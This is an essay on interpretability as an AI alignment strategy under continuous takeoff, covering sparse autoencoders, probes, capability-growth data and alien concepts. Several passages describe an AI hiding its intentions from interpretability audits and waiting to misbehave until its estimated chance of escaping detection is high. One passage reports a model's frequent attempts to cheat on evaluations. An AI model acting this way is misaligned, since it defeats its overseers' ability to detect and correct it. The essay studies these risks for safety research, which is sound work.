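# Which critiques of interpretability as an alignment strategy survive continuous takeoff

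## Interpretability as a safety strategy and the idea of continuous takeoff

Interpretability is the study of a neural network's internal workings in order to explain, predict or change what it does. A neural network is a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which a training procedure sets by repeatedly correcting them on data. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) observes that developers design only the training process and almost never understand the mechanisms it produces.

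Interpretability matters for alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Tests of behaviour cover only the situations testers think of, and a system could behave well in all of them for a bad reason. Interpretability researchers hope to examine the reason directly. Critics doubt that they will succeed, or succeed in time. Part of the dispute depends on how AI capability will grow. It may grow in small steps, each giving researchers a model similar to the last, or it may leap to a system on which none of the existing tools work.

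### Four uses

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, written by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger in 2019, is an early statement of the case for interpretability as a safety strategy. Olah led an interpretability team at OpenAI at the time and later moved to Anthropic. The post is based on long exchanges between the two, but Hubinger warns that it is his own interpretation and may not match Olah's views. It lists four uses of interpretability, in Olah's order of importance.

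Auditing ranks first among the uses of interpretability. Before releasing a model, its developers use every tool they have to examine its internals and check what it has learned. If it has learned a dangerous proxy for the intended goal, they discard it and train another. Olah's team measured its progress at this with an "auditing game". One researcher alters an image classifier, for example so that it labels any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. A second researcher must then identify the alteration from the network's internals alone, without looking at the cases it gets wrong. The game is meant to measure whether the tools catch problems reliably rather than by luck. Hubinger says this kind of auditing helps as long as the model is not actively deceiving the tools.

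Engineers who knew why a model works could design the next one deliberately instead of trying techniques until a benchmark score goes up. Olah also expected professional habits to change, and he used bridges to explain how. People who have only seen bridges made by piling up wood may not know what there is to worry about in a bigger one, but once they have seen a proper structural analysis, they will notice when it is missing.

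Interpretability could also provide feedback on a model's reasoning. Training usually rewards outputs, but with good enough tools, trainers could also reward or penalise the internal process, much as a teacher asks students to show their work. Olah and his co-authors had themselves warned that a model optimised to look right in the researchers' interface may end up only looking right.

The last use is the microscope. Developers would train a model only to predict, never let it act, and then examine its internals to find out what it had learned about the world. People would then act on that knowledge themselves. Hubinger contrasts Google Translate, which outputs translations, with an interface that would give access to all the linguistic knowledge stored inside it. Olah thought AI agents would probably outcompete microscopes, and he placed most of his hope in the other uses.

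These uses have different requirements. An audit is worthwhile if it finds one serious flaw. A microscope is of little use unless people can understand what the model has learned. Feedback in training requires a reading that stays accurate even though training creates pressure to make it inaccurate. An objection that rules out microscopes may therefore not weaken the case for auditing.

### The strong claim and the weak claim

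A more important distinction for judging the critics is between the strong claim that interpretability can show that a model is safe and the weak claim that it adds useful evidence about whether the model is safe.

*Transparency and AGI safety*, an essay written when GPT-3 was the model researchers were trying to understand, clearly states the strong claim. In its scenario, researchers can read all of a network's knowledge off its weights. Because learning is gradual, they could notice a model acquiring a dangerous competence and shut it down before it had finished. The essay presents this as the basis for a solution to the risk from AI that is complete in theory, but concedes that the field is nowhere near such transparency. Olah, as Hubinger reports, similarly hopes for a kind of reverse compilation that would turn a network into code people can understand, possibly as long as the entire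 Linux kernel but faithful to the model. Ambitious interpretability is the usual name for this aim of reverse-engineering a network nearly completely, so that strong claims about its safety can rest on the result.

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, comes close to the weak claim. He says that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, he would rely in the near term on a massive amount of adversarial behavioural testing, with interpretability in support. Interpretability would also be a long-term investment for when behavioural tests start to fail, which he thinks they inevitably will as the stakes rise. Potts is enthusiastic about the field, but in August 2025 he could not point to a safety success that it had produced. His example is GPT-4o, which began to flatter its users to an extreme degree. As far as the public knows, people noticed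 the problem in the model's behaviour and fixed it through training and prompt design, without analysing its internals. The research programme that fits the weak claim is pragmatic interpretability, which applies partial knowledge of a network's internals to specific safety tasks, using any method that works. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has since moved towards it.

The weak claim requires a much less reliable audit than the strong claim. Suppose that developers put the chance that a new model is dangerous at 10 per cent, and that their audit catches a quarter of dangerous models and never raises a false alarm. If the audit raises an alarm, the developers know the model is dangerous, so the audit was worth having. If it raises no alarm, the chance of danger falls only to about 7.7 per cent. The audit would have to catch 99 per cent of dangerous models to bring that figure down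 to about 0.1 per cent. Partial tools can therefore be enough for the weak claim but not for the strong one, so a critic who proves that the tools will always be partial has refuted only the strong claim.

Writers on the subject do not always distinguish the two claims. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to accomplish other practical goals. Predicting behaviour on arbitrary inputs would do much to establish the strong claim, but other practical goals can be accomplished without establishing it.

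### How the tools work

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) worked through a small example that uses most of the tools. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model from October 2024 that is now several generations old, the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin". A person would probably get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. The model might do the same, or it might have memorised a similar sentence from its training text, and the answer would look identical in both cases.

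A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. Attention layers move information between token positions. They alternate with layers that process each position separately, using many simple units called neurons. The numbers computed along the way are called activations. Researchers with full access to the model can record every activation, but it is difficult to work out what the activations represent.

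The obvious approach is to find out what each neuron responds to. It mostly fails, because a single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation starts from features. A feature is a pattern of internal activity, often a direction in the space of activations, that stands for something the model tracks, such as Texas. Models seem to store more features than they have neurons, which researchers call superposition. To see how this is possible, take an imaginary layer with two neurons, so that every activation is a point on a plane, and give three features directions 120 degrees apart:

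- Texas: (1, 0)
- capital: (−0.5, 0.87)
- rabbit: (−0.5, −0.87)

The first neuron is nonzero for all three features, so it is hard to tell from its value alone which of them is present. When Texas and capital are both active at strength 1, the activation is their sum, (0.5, 0.87).

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to undo this packing. It rewrites an activation x as a weighted sum of directions from a large learned dictionary,

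x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ,

where m is much larger than the number of neurons and no weight f is negative. In the standard form, training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights. The toy layer shows what the penalty is for. Its three directions add up to zero, so the weights (1, 1, 0) and (2, 2, 1) produce exactly the same activation. The penalty favours the smaller set, and the SAE reports Texas and capital without rabbit. That is a preference for simple descriptions, of course, and it carries no guarantee that the model's own computation divides up in the same way. Sharkey and colleagues count the lack of solid theoretical foundations for such decompositions among the field's open problems. Nor does the SAE name anything. Researchers label a feature by reading passages of text on which it becomes active and judging what they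 have in common.

A probe works in the opposite direction, starting from a concept the researcher has chosen. The researcher collects activations from texts that involve the concept and texts that do not, then trains a simple classifier, often just a weighted sum of the activations with a cut-off, to tell the two sets apart. Probes take little compute to train, but a probe for Texas will never reveal a feature that nobody thought to look for. It may also detect something that accompanies the concept but plays no part in producing the answer.

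For the Dallas sentence, Lindsey and colleagues used a relative of the SAE called a cross-layer transcoder, which replaces the model's neurons with 30 million features. They then drew an attribution graph. Its nodes are the features active on this sentence, and its arrows show how strongly each feature promotes or suppresses the others. After pruning the weak connections and grouping similar features by hand, they could trace a route through the graph. Features for Dallas promote features for Texas, and features for "capital" promote a group that the researchers labelled "say a capital". Texas and "say a capital" together promote "say Austin". A shortcut runs alongside this two-step route, so memory and inference both seem to contribute.

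The graph describes the stand-in, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude itself. Lindsey and colleagues tested it by steering, which means adding or subtracting a direction in a model's activations to change its behaviour. When they suppressed the Dallas features in the original model, the Texas features weakened, "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model answered with something that was not a capital. In the most telling test, they replaced the Texas features with the California features from a matching sentence about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". They had fixed their labels and groups before measuring these effects, which makes it harder to dismiss the result as an explanation fitted afterwards.

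The same methods can reveal information that the finished text does not show. Given a first line ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. Steering them there changed the final word, while steering them at other positions had no effect. Alignment researchers hope to detect harmful plans in the same way, before a model carries them out.

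Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge how far they are from that. Their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they found planned words in only about half of the poems. Every graph contains "error nodes", which stand for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce and which nobody can interpret. The method also takes the attention patterns as given without explaining them. Even a successful graph captures only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. These results are good support for the weak claim, at least for a model of that size, but very little support for the strong claim.

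### Continuous and discontinuous takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that it would probably be slow, by which he meant that world output would double over a complete four-year interval before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, so even a slow takeoff would be an upheaval. His main reason was that people usually build a slightly worse version of a thing first, and a slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI would already transform the world.

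A reply, apparently by Christiano himself, to the post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* shows that the test is a poor guide to the size of the steps. Suppose that AI output simply adds to human output and triples every year. In the year when AI goes from matching human output to three times as much, the total rises from 2 to 4, so the economy doubles. Four years before that year began, AI output was 1/81 of human output, so the total took four years to grow from about 1.01 to 2. A steady tripling therefore falls almost exactly on the border between slow and fast. A steady quadrupling would count as fast, although no year departs from the trend. The reply puts the chance of a fast takeoff by this test at 40 to 50 per cent, up from 30, but the chance of a sudden leap out of nowhere at less than 10 per cent.

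Large jumps in capability are what matter for interpretability, so continuous takeoff is better defined as growth in AI capability without large jumps between successive systems. A capability jump is a gain from one system to the next that is far larger than the previous trend would predict, and a takeoff with such a jump is discontinuous. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* makes a similar distinction. It requires a switch to a new mode of growth, visible as a step in capability or in its rate of change, so a single very steep curve counts as fast but not discontinuous.

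Continuity therefore depends on the size of the steps, not on how long they take. If each of ten successive models scores five points higher than the last, the series is continuous whether it takes ten years or ten months. Image generators went from crude grey faces in 2014 to nearly photographic ones in 2018 without any single project leaping far ahead of the rest. *davidson on takeoff speeds* reports Tom Davidson's forecast that AI will go from a fifth of all human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, with clearly superhuman systems within another year. The forecast has no break in the curve. The blogger Raemon, in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, weakly expects smooth takeoffs to be faster than abrupt ones, because AI contributes to AI research throughout a smooth takeoff.

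Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes the same distinction in its planning. It assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities rise fairly smoothly with computing power, data and research effort, but it makes no assumption about how fast they rise in calendar time. If AI systems take over much of the research, capabilities might rise sharply within months and still be on trend for the effort spent. The assumption also allows surprises, provided they are rare, confined to narrow skills, and never take a model from complete inability to reliable performance in a single step.

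Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known defender of the opposite view, replied to *Takeoff speeds* in a published discussion (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He granted that every powerful system will have precursors but denied that their effects must be anything like as large. His example was chimpanzees, which share most of the human brain's design but have never built a nuclear plant. In another example, which bears directly on auditing, an AI that could hide 95 per cent of the meaning of its actions from its operators would have reason to wait, and to act only once it could hide everything. A slight difference in ability may therefore completely change how an AI behaves. This shows that smooth progress need not bring ample warning, though it does not refute continuity as defined above, which is a claim about capability.

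Critics and defenders of interpretability care about takeoff because a tool that works on this year's model helps with next year's only if the two are similar enough. Hubinger made this connection in 2019. Using Olah's curve of interpretability against model strength, he expected the tools to remain useful up to human-level AI and perhaps not very far past it. He added that this would still be valuable under continuous takeoff, presumably because the last models people could read would be only slightly weaker than the first ones they could not. DeepMind's plan also relies on continuity, which lets developers test their methods on each system and find the faulty assumptions before the next one arrives. A large jump would remove that opportunity. If the steps are small but very fast, the models may still advance faster than the tools, a separate worry that Dario Amodei of Anthropic pressed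 in "The Urgency of Interpretability". Continuity, on any of these definitions, also describes what models can do, whereas the tools depend on how models do it. A continuous takeoff does not by itself rule out that two systems with nearly equal scores could work quite differently inside.

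## How to test whether an objection needs a capability jump

A critic who predicts that interpretability tools will fail on future models usually assumes something about how those models will arrive. One way to expose the assumption is to imagine four courses that AI progress could take and look for the mildest one on which the objection would still hold. This test is original to this reference and is not an established method.

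- Progress stops today. Researchers keep the present models and can study them for as long as they like. An objection that still applies is pace-independent.
- Models improve in small steps, with ample time between them. Researchers finish adapting and checking their tools on each model before the next one arrives. An objection that first applies here is level-dependent: models must pass some level of capability, but it does not matter how slowly they reach it.
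- Models improve in small steps, with little time between them. Each new model arrives before the tools for the last one are ready. An objection that first applies here is rate-dependent.
- One step is large enough to be a capability jump. An objection that needs this is jump-dependent.

In a continuous takeoff, models improve in small steps, whether quickly or slowly, so continuity removes only the jump-dependent objections. Rate-dependent objections survive if the takeoff is also fast. The error nodes in Lindsey and colleagues' graphs would be a gap in our understanding of Claude 3.5 Haiku even if nobody trained another model. Hubinger's expectation that the tools would stop being useful somewhere past human level is level-dependent, and Amodei's fear that models will improve faster than the tools is rate-dependent.

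An objection needs a capability jump if it would be incorrect without one. It isn't enough that a jump would make the objection more serious, since that is true of nearly every objection. Many objections have several premises, which may belong to different cases. Suppose a critic argues that stronger models will work differently inside, that researchers' labels will then be wrong, and that nobody will find out in time. The first two premises could come true even in a very slow takeoff, but the words "in time" make the whole argument rate-dependent. Without them, the critic would have a weaker conclusion that holds in more scenarios.

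### How far a model grows while researchers rebuild a tool

Whether researchers have enough time between models depends on how long frontier capability takes to double and how long they take to rebuild a tool, for example by training a new SAE, labelling its features and checking the labels by steering. If capability doubles every D months and rebuilding takes L months, capability grows by a factor of 2^(L/D) before the tool is ready.

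The best-known doubling times come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, at which the model succeeds half the time. In its January update, METR (2026) found that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days, or roughly seven months, since 2019, and every 131 days, a little over four months, since 2023. Rebuilding times of two and twelve months, chosen only for illustration, give these growth factors:

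| Capability doubles every | Rebuilding takes 2 months | Rebuilding takes 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.4-fold | 8-fold |
| 7 months | 1.2-fold | 3.3-fold |

In this example, faster tool-building helps more than slower AI progress. Cutting the rebuilding time from twelve months to two reduces an eightfold gap to 1.4-fold, while slowing the models from a four-month to a seven-month doubling reduces it only to 3.3-fold. If neither duration changes, the tools stay eightfold behind. If the doubling time shortens to two months, a twelve-month rebuild leaves a 64-fold gap, and researchers would have to work twice as fast to get back to eightfold. There is a separate dispute about whether they could do so, perhaps with AI systems doing much of the interpretability research.

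The same numbers show how a hurried series of small steps differs from a jump. Suppose a developer finishes a model every two months and capability doubles every four. Each model is 1.4 times as capable as the last, and the sixth is eight times as capable as the one the researchers started with. Researchers who have fallen behind can still go back to the five models in between and find where their tools began to fail. If one model brings the whole eightfold gain, they have no intermediate models to study, however fast they work.

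Task length is only a proxy for how hard a model is to interpret. A model with eight times the horizon need not have eight times as many features, and a tool built for its predecessor may still work on it, or may have stopped working well before the horizon grew that much. Even as a measure of ability, the horizon depends heavily on the kind of task. METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software work. The calculation therefore estimates how fast models diverge from the ones the tools were built for. Researchers have to test a tool on the next model to find out how much divergence it can handle.

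### A leap on one benchmark

Measures of capability can disagree about whether a step was large, as two of them did in 2026. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into its Capabilities Index. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150, and its September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra puts that OpenAI model at 167. That is about 16 points a year, close to the 14 a year that Epoch gives as the trend since September 2024. By contrast, scores rose steeply on ARC-AGI-3, which measures how efficiently a model learns to solve puzzles in unfamiliar environments. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, put the best score at the March 2026 launch at 0.5 per cent in its paper *ARC-AGI-3*, and reported 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5 in July. Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the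 AGI era*, and the foundation's president called its performance "a meaningful step change".

Both measures can be right, because modest gains in an underlying skill can produce a large jump in a benchmark score. Suppose a benchmark requires twenty correct moves in a row. A model that gets 80 per cent of single moves right passes about 1 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent it passes 12 per cent of the time, at 97 per cent 54 per cent, and at 99 per cent 82 per cent. An average over many benchmarks hides these jumps because they happen at different times. Single tasks show the same pattern. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that when METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long and always failed on another third.

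Astra's ARC-AGI-3 result also shows that a score can jump without any change to the network. Astra scored 37 points higher, at 99.9 per cent, when the testers ran it with a different harness, the software that connects a model to its task. The weights were the same in both runs, so any tool that researchers had fitted to them would have been analysing the same network. Such a jump is much less worrying for interpretability than one that comes from a new way of computing.

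Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI capability has no scale on which each extra point means the same improvement, the way each degree Celsius means the same rise in temperature. Without such a scale, calling one model a big leap and another a small increment has no exact meaning. If Lewis is right, this is more of a problem for jump-dependent objections, which require measuring the distance between models, than for level-dependent ones. We can judge that a model has passed a certain level just by ranking it against others, and benchmarks do that tolerably well.

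The measure should fit the objection. A broad capability index, though flawed, is the best available measure for objections that depend on general competence. But if an objection depends on one skill, such as recognising a safety test, a sudden improvement in that skill counts as a jump for that objection, even if the index rises steadily.

### A change of strategy without a jump in ability

Smooth growth in ability can also lead to an abrupt change in behaviour. A model might have a goal its developers would forbid, and estimate its chance p of getting away with pursuing it. If the payoff is 1 for success, −9 for getting caught and 0 for behaving well, the model misbehaves when the expected payoff of misbehaving, p − 9(1 − p), is above zero, which means when p is above 0.9. If three successive models estimate p at 0.83, 0.87 and 0.91, their ability has risen by the same small amount each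 time, but only the last one misbehaves.

Yudkowsky's example of an AI that waits until it can hide everything has this form. He makes the argument more generally in an essay on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) website. He says an AI first considers actually overpowering its makers when it fully expects to succeed, so the problem may never appear in weaker systems. By the four-case test, this objection is level-dependent, because the threshold would exist even if ten years passed between models. In the same essay, Yudkowsky also expects that a sharp gain in capability would break many safeguards at about the same time, much as modern technology, including contraception, reached humans in one late burst. That argument requires the gain to be sharp, so it is at least rate-dependent, and it is jump-dependent if the gain has to come in a single model.

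Interpretability could be most useful just before such a threshold. In the imagined example every model computes p, so a probe might find the estimate at 0.83 while behavioural tests still found nothing wrong. Yudkowsky's version is less hopeful, because if a model doesn't seriously evaluate the option before the threshold, a probe may find little until then. He accepts that developers who foresee a problem could deliberately cause it early, in a weaker model. But they would have to foresee all the really dangerous problems and produce each in a form whose solution still works later, which he thinks sounds hard. Slower progress would give developers more time to try, but they would still need to work out what to look for. All this can happen without any sudden reorganisation of the network during training, and without the "sharp left turn" that *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* reviews, in which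 capability suddenly increases and alignment doesn't keep up.

### The shape of recent progress

METR's time-horizon data from 2019 to March 2025 fit an exponential curve much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would approach infinity at a fixed date. Growth has sped up since then. METR's January figures put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, although the older set of tasks gave 109. The researchers had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks. The post *METR Time Horizons* interpreted the update as an increase from 3.3-fold to roughly tenfold growth a year, and expected growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027.

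The difference in speed matters even if no step is large. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon, extended the trend and projected that it would reach tasks of a working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. METR later estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. A working month is just under four doublings from there, which would take a little over two years at one doubling every seven months, or about 15 months at one every four.

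The steps between models look moderate, as far as anyone can measure them. In the January table, the horizon rises from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 121 for OpenAI's o3, 214 for GPT-5 and 320 for Claude Opus 4.5, which are increases of 2.0, 1.8 and 1.5 times. Opus 4.6 then more than doubled Opus 4.5's horizon, although METR added the two to its chart only two months apart. If the horizon doubles every four months, it should grow by a factor of 1.4 in two months.

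That might look like a jump, but the measurement is too weak to establish one. METR's range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, as Understanding AI points out. In a post on its modelling choices, METR (2026) reports that the estimate falls from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes if one counts only the tasks that METR has kept private. Measured against the 320 minutes for Opus 4.5, the step is then about 1.35-fold, close to the trend. The method behind the estimate is also delicate. METR models the chance of success on a task of length t as

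1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Occasional failures on very easy tasks flatten the whole curve and push h up. When the post's author replaced Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with successes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, although the altered record describes a better model.

By May 2026 the best models had become too capable for METR's tasks, and METR warned that time-horizon measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June METR (2026) found that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's frequent attempts to cheat. METR's horizon series would therefore have been a poor way to detect any capability jump in mid-2026.

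Epoch's index has no such ceiling yet. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that five index points correspond to one doubling of the 80 per cent time horizon, the length of task a model completes four times in five. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every 4.3 months. This agrees well with METR's figure since 2023, but the agreement is weak confirmation because the rule comes from models that METR had measured.

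### Faster growth or a single step

There is newer evidence on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* in November 2026. The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

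The result is less certain than it sounds. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 with models from other companies included. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR itself warned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster.

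People also dispute whether the data show a steeper slope or a single step. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone could be read as one step at Claude Mythos and an unchanged rate otherwise. He thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out, because with them the whole line is steeper. The Indian Express gives the dates on which three of those models finished training: one in July, one in August or September and one in September or October. A new model every month or two leaves little time to rebuild a tool. It also means the public can see a jump where the developer saw several small steps, because a release may skip the models in between. Only interpretability researchers inside the company could have studied those models.

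Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, worries that each round will leave less time to check a model before it helps build the next. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that superintelligence would follow within a year if the acceleration compounds, but calls this a naive extrapolation. Both are forecasts, and the data so far cover only one change of pace at one company.

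Data on real research work show slower and more uneven growth. Naam uses figures that OpenAI published in September and updated in November, along with similar ones from Google. He estimates that AI completes tasks of about 16 minutes 80 per cent of the time inside OpenAI, after his own adjustments, and tasks of nine minutes inside Google. Estimates based on the capability index are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. The November update, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), reports that agents' success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13 to 35 per cent. These are large gains for seven months, but success varied with the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and only 35 per cent of those that involved launching them.

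*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, adds longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). The newest step between OpenAI's flagship models is small. By OpenAI's own results, GPT-6.2 Astra, launched on 17 November, scored 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional assignments (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026).

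Ability on tasks with checkable answers has been doubling about every four months, possibly faster, and the steps METR could measure with any confidence were about twofold or less. The pace on open-ended research work is slower and less certain. Scores on individual benchmarks have jumped, but no broad measure has shown a general jump, although METR could have missed a moderate one in the strongest models of 2026.

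## Alien concepts in stronger models

Interpretability tools could work perfectly and still leave researchers with a feature that nobody understands. An alien concept is a feature a model relies on that matches no concept humans have. The objection based on such concepts can be stated in two premises and a conclusion:

1. Stronger models rely on concepts that humans lack.
2. Interpretability has to express a model's features in human terms.
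3. So interpretability fails on the strongest models, where it matters most.

The conclusion doesn't follow yet. A model could use a thousand alien concepts for protein chemistry and an ordinary one for lying to its operators, and an auditor checking only for lying would not need to understand the alien ones. The critic has to add that the alien concepts occur in the computations auditors need to read, or that a partial reading is worthless. The critic also has to claim that people cannot learn the concepts, or cannot learn them in time, and not just that they lack them now. Most of the dispute is about these added claims.

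### Yudkowsky's version and Olah's

In item 33 of *AGI Ruin*, a list on the MIRI website of reasons to expect AI to be lethal, Yudkowsky argues that an AI's thoughts are not built from the concepts people use and are "utterly alien on a staggering scale". He says nobody knows what GPT-3 is thinking, partly because its matrices are opaque and partly because what lies behind them would very likely not translate into comprehensible human thought. On this view, the translation problem would remain even if better tools made the matrices readable.

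The claim that a model's contents are utterly alien is about GPT-3, so we can test it without waiting for stronger models. Lindsey and colleagues' experiments count against it. When they swapped Claude 3.5 Haiku's Texas features for California ones, its answer changed from Austin to Sacramento, which would be unlikely if its contents were utterly alien. But researchers can only report the features they can name, and they can name them wrongly. A feature that seems to stand for "stop" might respond only to "don't stop", and a researcher who looked at a few strong examples would miss the difference. So "utterly" looks wrong for models of that strength, but we don't know what share of a model is alien.

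*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* describes interpretability as a curve with two peaks as models get stronger. Very simple models, such as linear regression, are easy to interpret. Somewhat larger ones are harder because they lack the capacity to express the necessary concepts and use confused ones instead. As models grow further, their concepts become crisper. For example, Olah had found the image classifier InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the weaker AlexNet. He expected this improvement to continue until about human level. He thought concepts would stay crisp beyond that point but become increasingly alien.

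The observations behind the curve come from its rising part, and the fall past human level was a hypothesis in 2019. Hubinger's remark that interpretability would still be useful under continuous takeoff assumes that models stay readable for long enough to matter. Continuity guarantees that there will be models in this readable period for people to study and use, but the length of the period also depends on the speed of progress. Suppose, arbitrarily, that models remain readable until they are eight times as capable as the first human-level system. That is three doublings, which would take 21 months if capability doubles every seven months and 12 months if it doubles every four. Hubinger also suspected that the fall is an artefact of assuming an unaided human overseer, since AI assistants might translate the concepts.

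A single curve may be too simple. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay on a University of Chicago website, predicts different outcomes for different kinds of concept. There may be no better way to tell dogs from other animals than by the features people already use, so a model that has learned those features has little reason to abandon them. In physics, by contrast, humans have repeatedly replaced their theoretical concepts since the ancient Greeks, and a more capable system would probably continue to replace them. The essay also predicts that AI systems will invent many concepts for special purposes, as people invented the pawn when they invented chess. Limited computing power slows the move to new concepts, since tasks such as aiming a cannon don't require quantum mechanics, but it becomes less of a constraint as systems get more powerful.

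The concepts of lying, harm and permission matter most to an auditor, but they fit none of these groups neatly. People act on these concepts, so representing them should help a model predict or persuade people. That is some reason to expect models to keep them, but nobody has shown that they will.

### Three things people call alien

Humans could learn some of the concepts that are now alien to them. The Chicago essay imagines a physicist who turns up in the year 500 with a bag of electronics and cannot explain how any of it works, because people would first have to learn a long chain of other ideas. Voltage was alien to everyone alive then, yet schoolchildren learn it now. In a similar example from Yudkowsky, people in the thirteenth century could study the complete design of an air conditioner and not see why the air comes out cold, but only because they didn't know the physics.

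Other concepts are easy to state but impossible for a person to use. One example is the set of chess positions from which White can force mate in exactly 200 moves. Anyone who knows the rules understands that description, but no grandmaster could recognise such a position by looking at it, or say which move preserves the win. If researchers found a feature for this concept, they could label it correctly and still be unable to predict the model's next move.

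A concept might also be too large to state. A fraud detector could have a feature that responds to ten million particular combinations of shop, hour and amount, with no shorter rule that generates the list. Any summary short enough for a person to read would be wrong about some cases.

Patient teaching can help only with concepts like voltage. For the mating positions, people can use a computer to apply the definition, but then they have to trust the computer. For the fraud feature, they have to settle for an approximation. Researchers can still measure or suppress any of these features without understanding it, because a probe reads a number and steering changes one, but they can't say what the number means.

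### Evidence from chess

Chess programs have been stronger than the best humans for many years, so researchers can use chess to study concepts past human level. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing human games or being rewarded for human-like play. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could still accurately predict many human chess concepts from the network's activations. AlphaZero had therefore become superhuman without losing those concepts. A second method, which didn't start from a list of human concepts, also found several factors that people could interpret.

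In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero's internal representations for concepts that humans lack, without deciding in advance what to look for. They kept only the candidates that they could teach to another network and that were novel compared with human play. Four top grandmasters then tried to solve positions that exemplified the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new positions. All four improved after studying the solutions.

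This is the best evidence that a concept can be alien and still learnable. But Schut and colleagues had discarded the unteachable candidates before any grandmaster saw a position, so the result doesn't show what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn. With four participants, practice might also account for some of the gain. The pupils were among the best players in the world, and probably few other people could have learned the same material. Choosing better moves is also different from being able to explain them, so an auditor who learned to recognise a concept from examples might not be able to tell anyone else what it was.

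In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) reach a gloomier conclusion about another chess network, a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. They trained probes for six human concepts, such as control of the centre and knight outposts, on activations from layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 of its 18 layers. In the early layers, their best method detected the concepts with about 80 to 85 per cent accuracy. By layer 15, accuracy was typically 50 to 65 per cent, which is close to guessing if positions with and without the concept are equally common. They interpret this decline as the network becoming more alien as its processing goes deeper.

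A more ordinary explanation is that the last layers of a network have to produce a move, and once the network has used the fact that a knight is well placed, it may no longer need to keep that fact where a simple probe can find it. A low score shows that the probe failed to recover a human concept, not that an alien one has replaced it. The scores also depend on the probe. The most elaborate of the three methods, which used the activations at every token position, generally did worse than the other two, although it had more information. Finally, the comparison is between layers of a single network, while Olah's curve is about models of different strength. Testing the curve would require running the same probes on a series of stronger and weaker networks.

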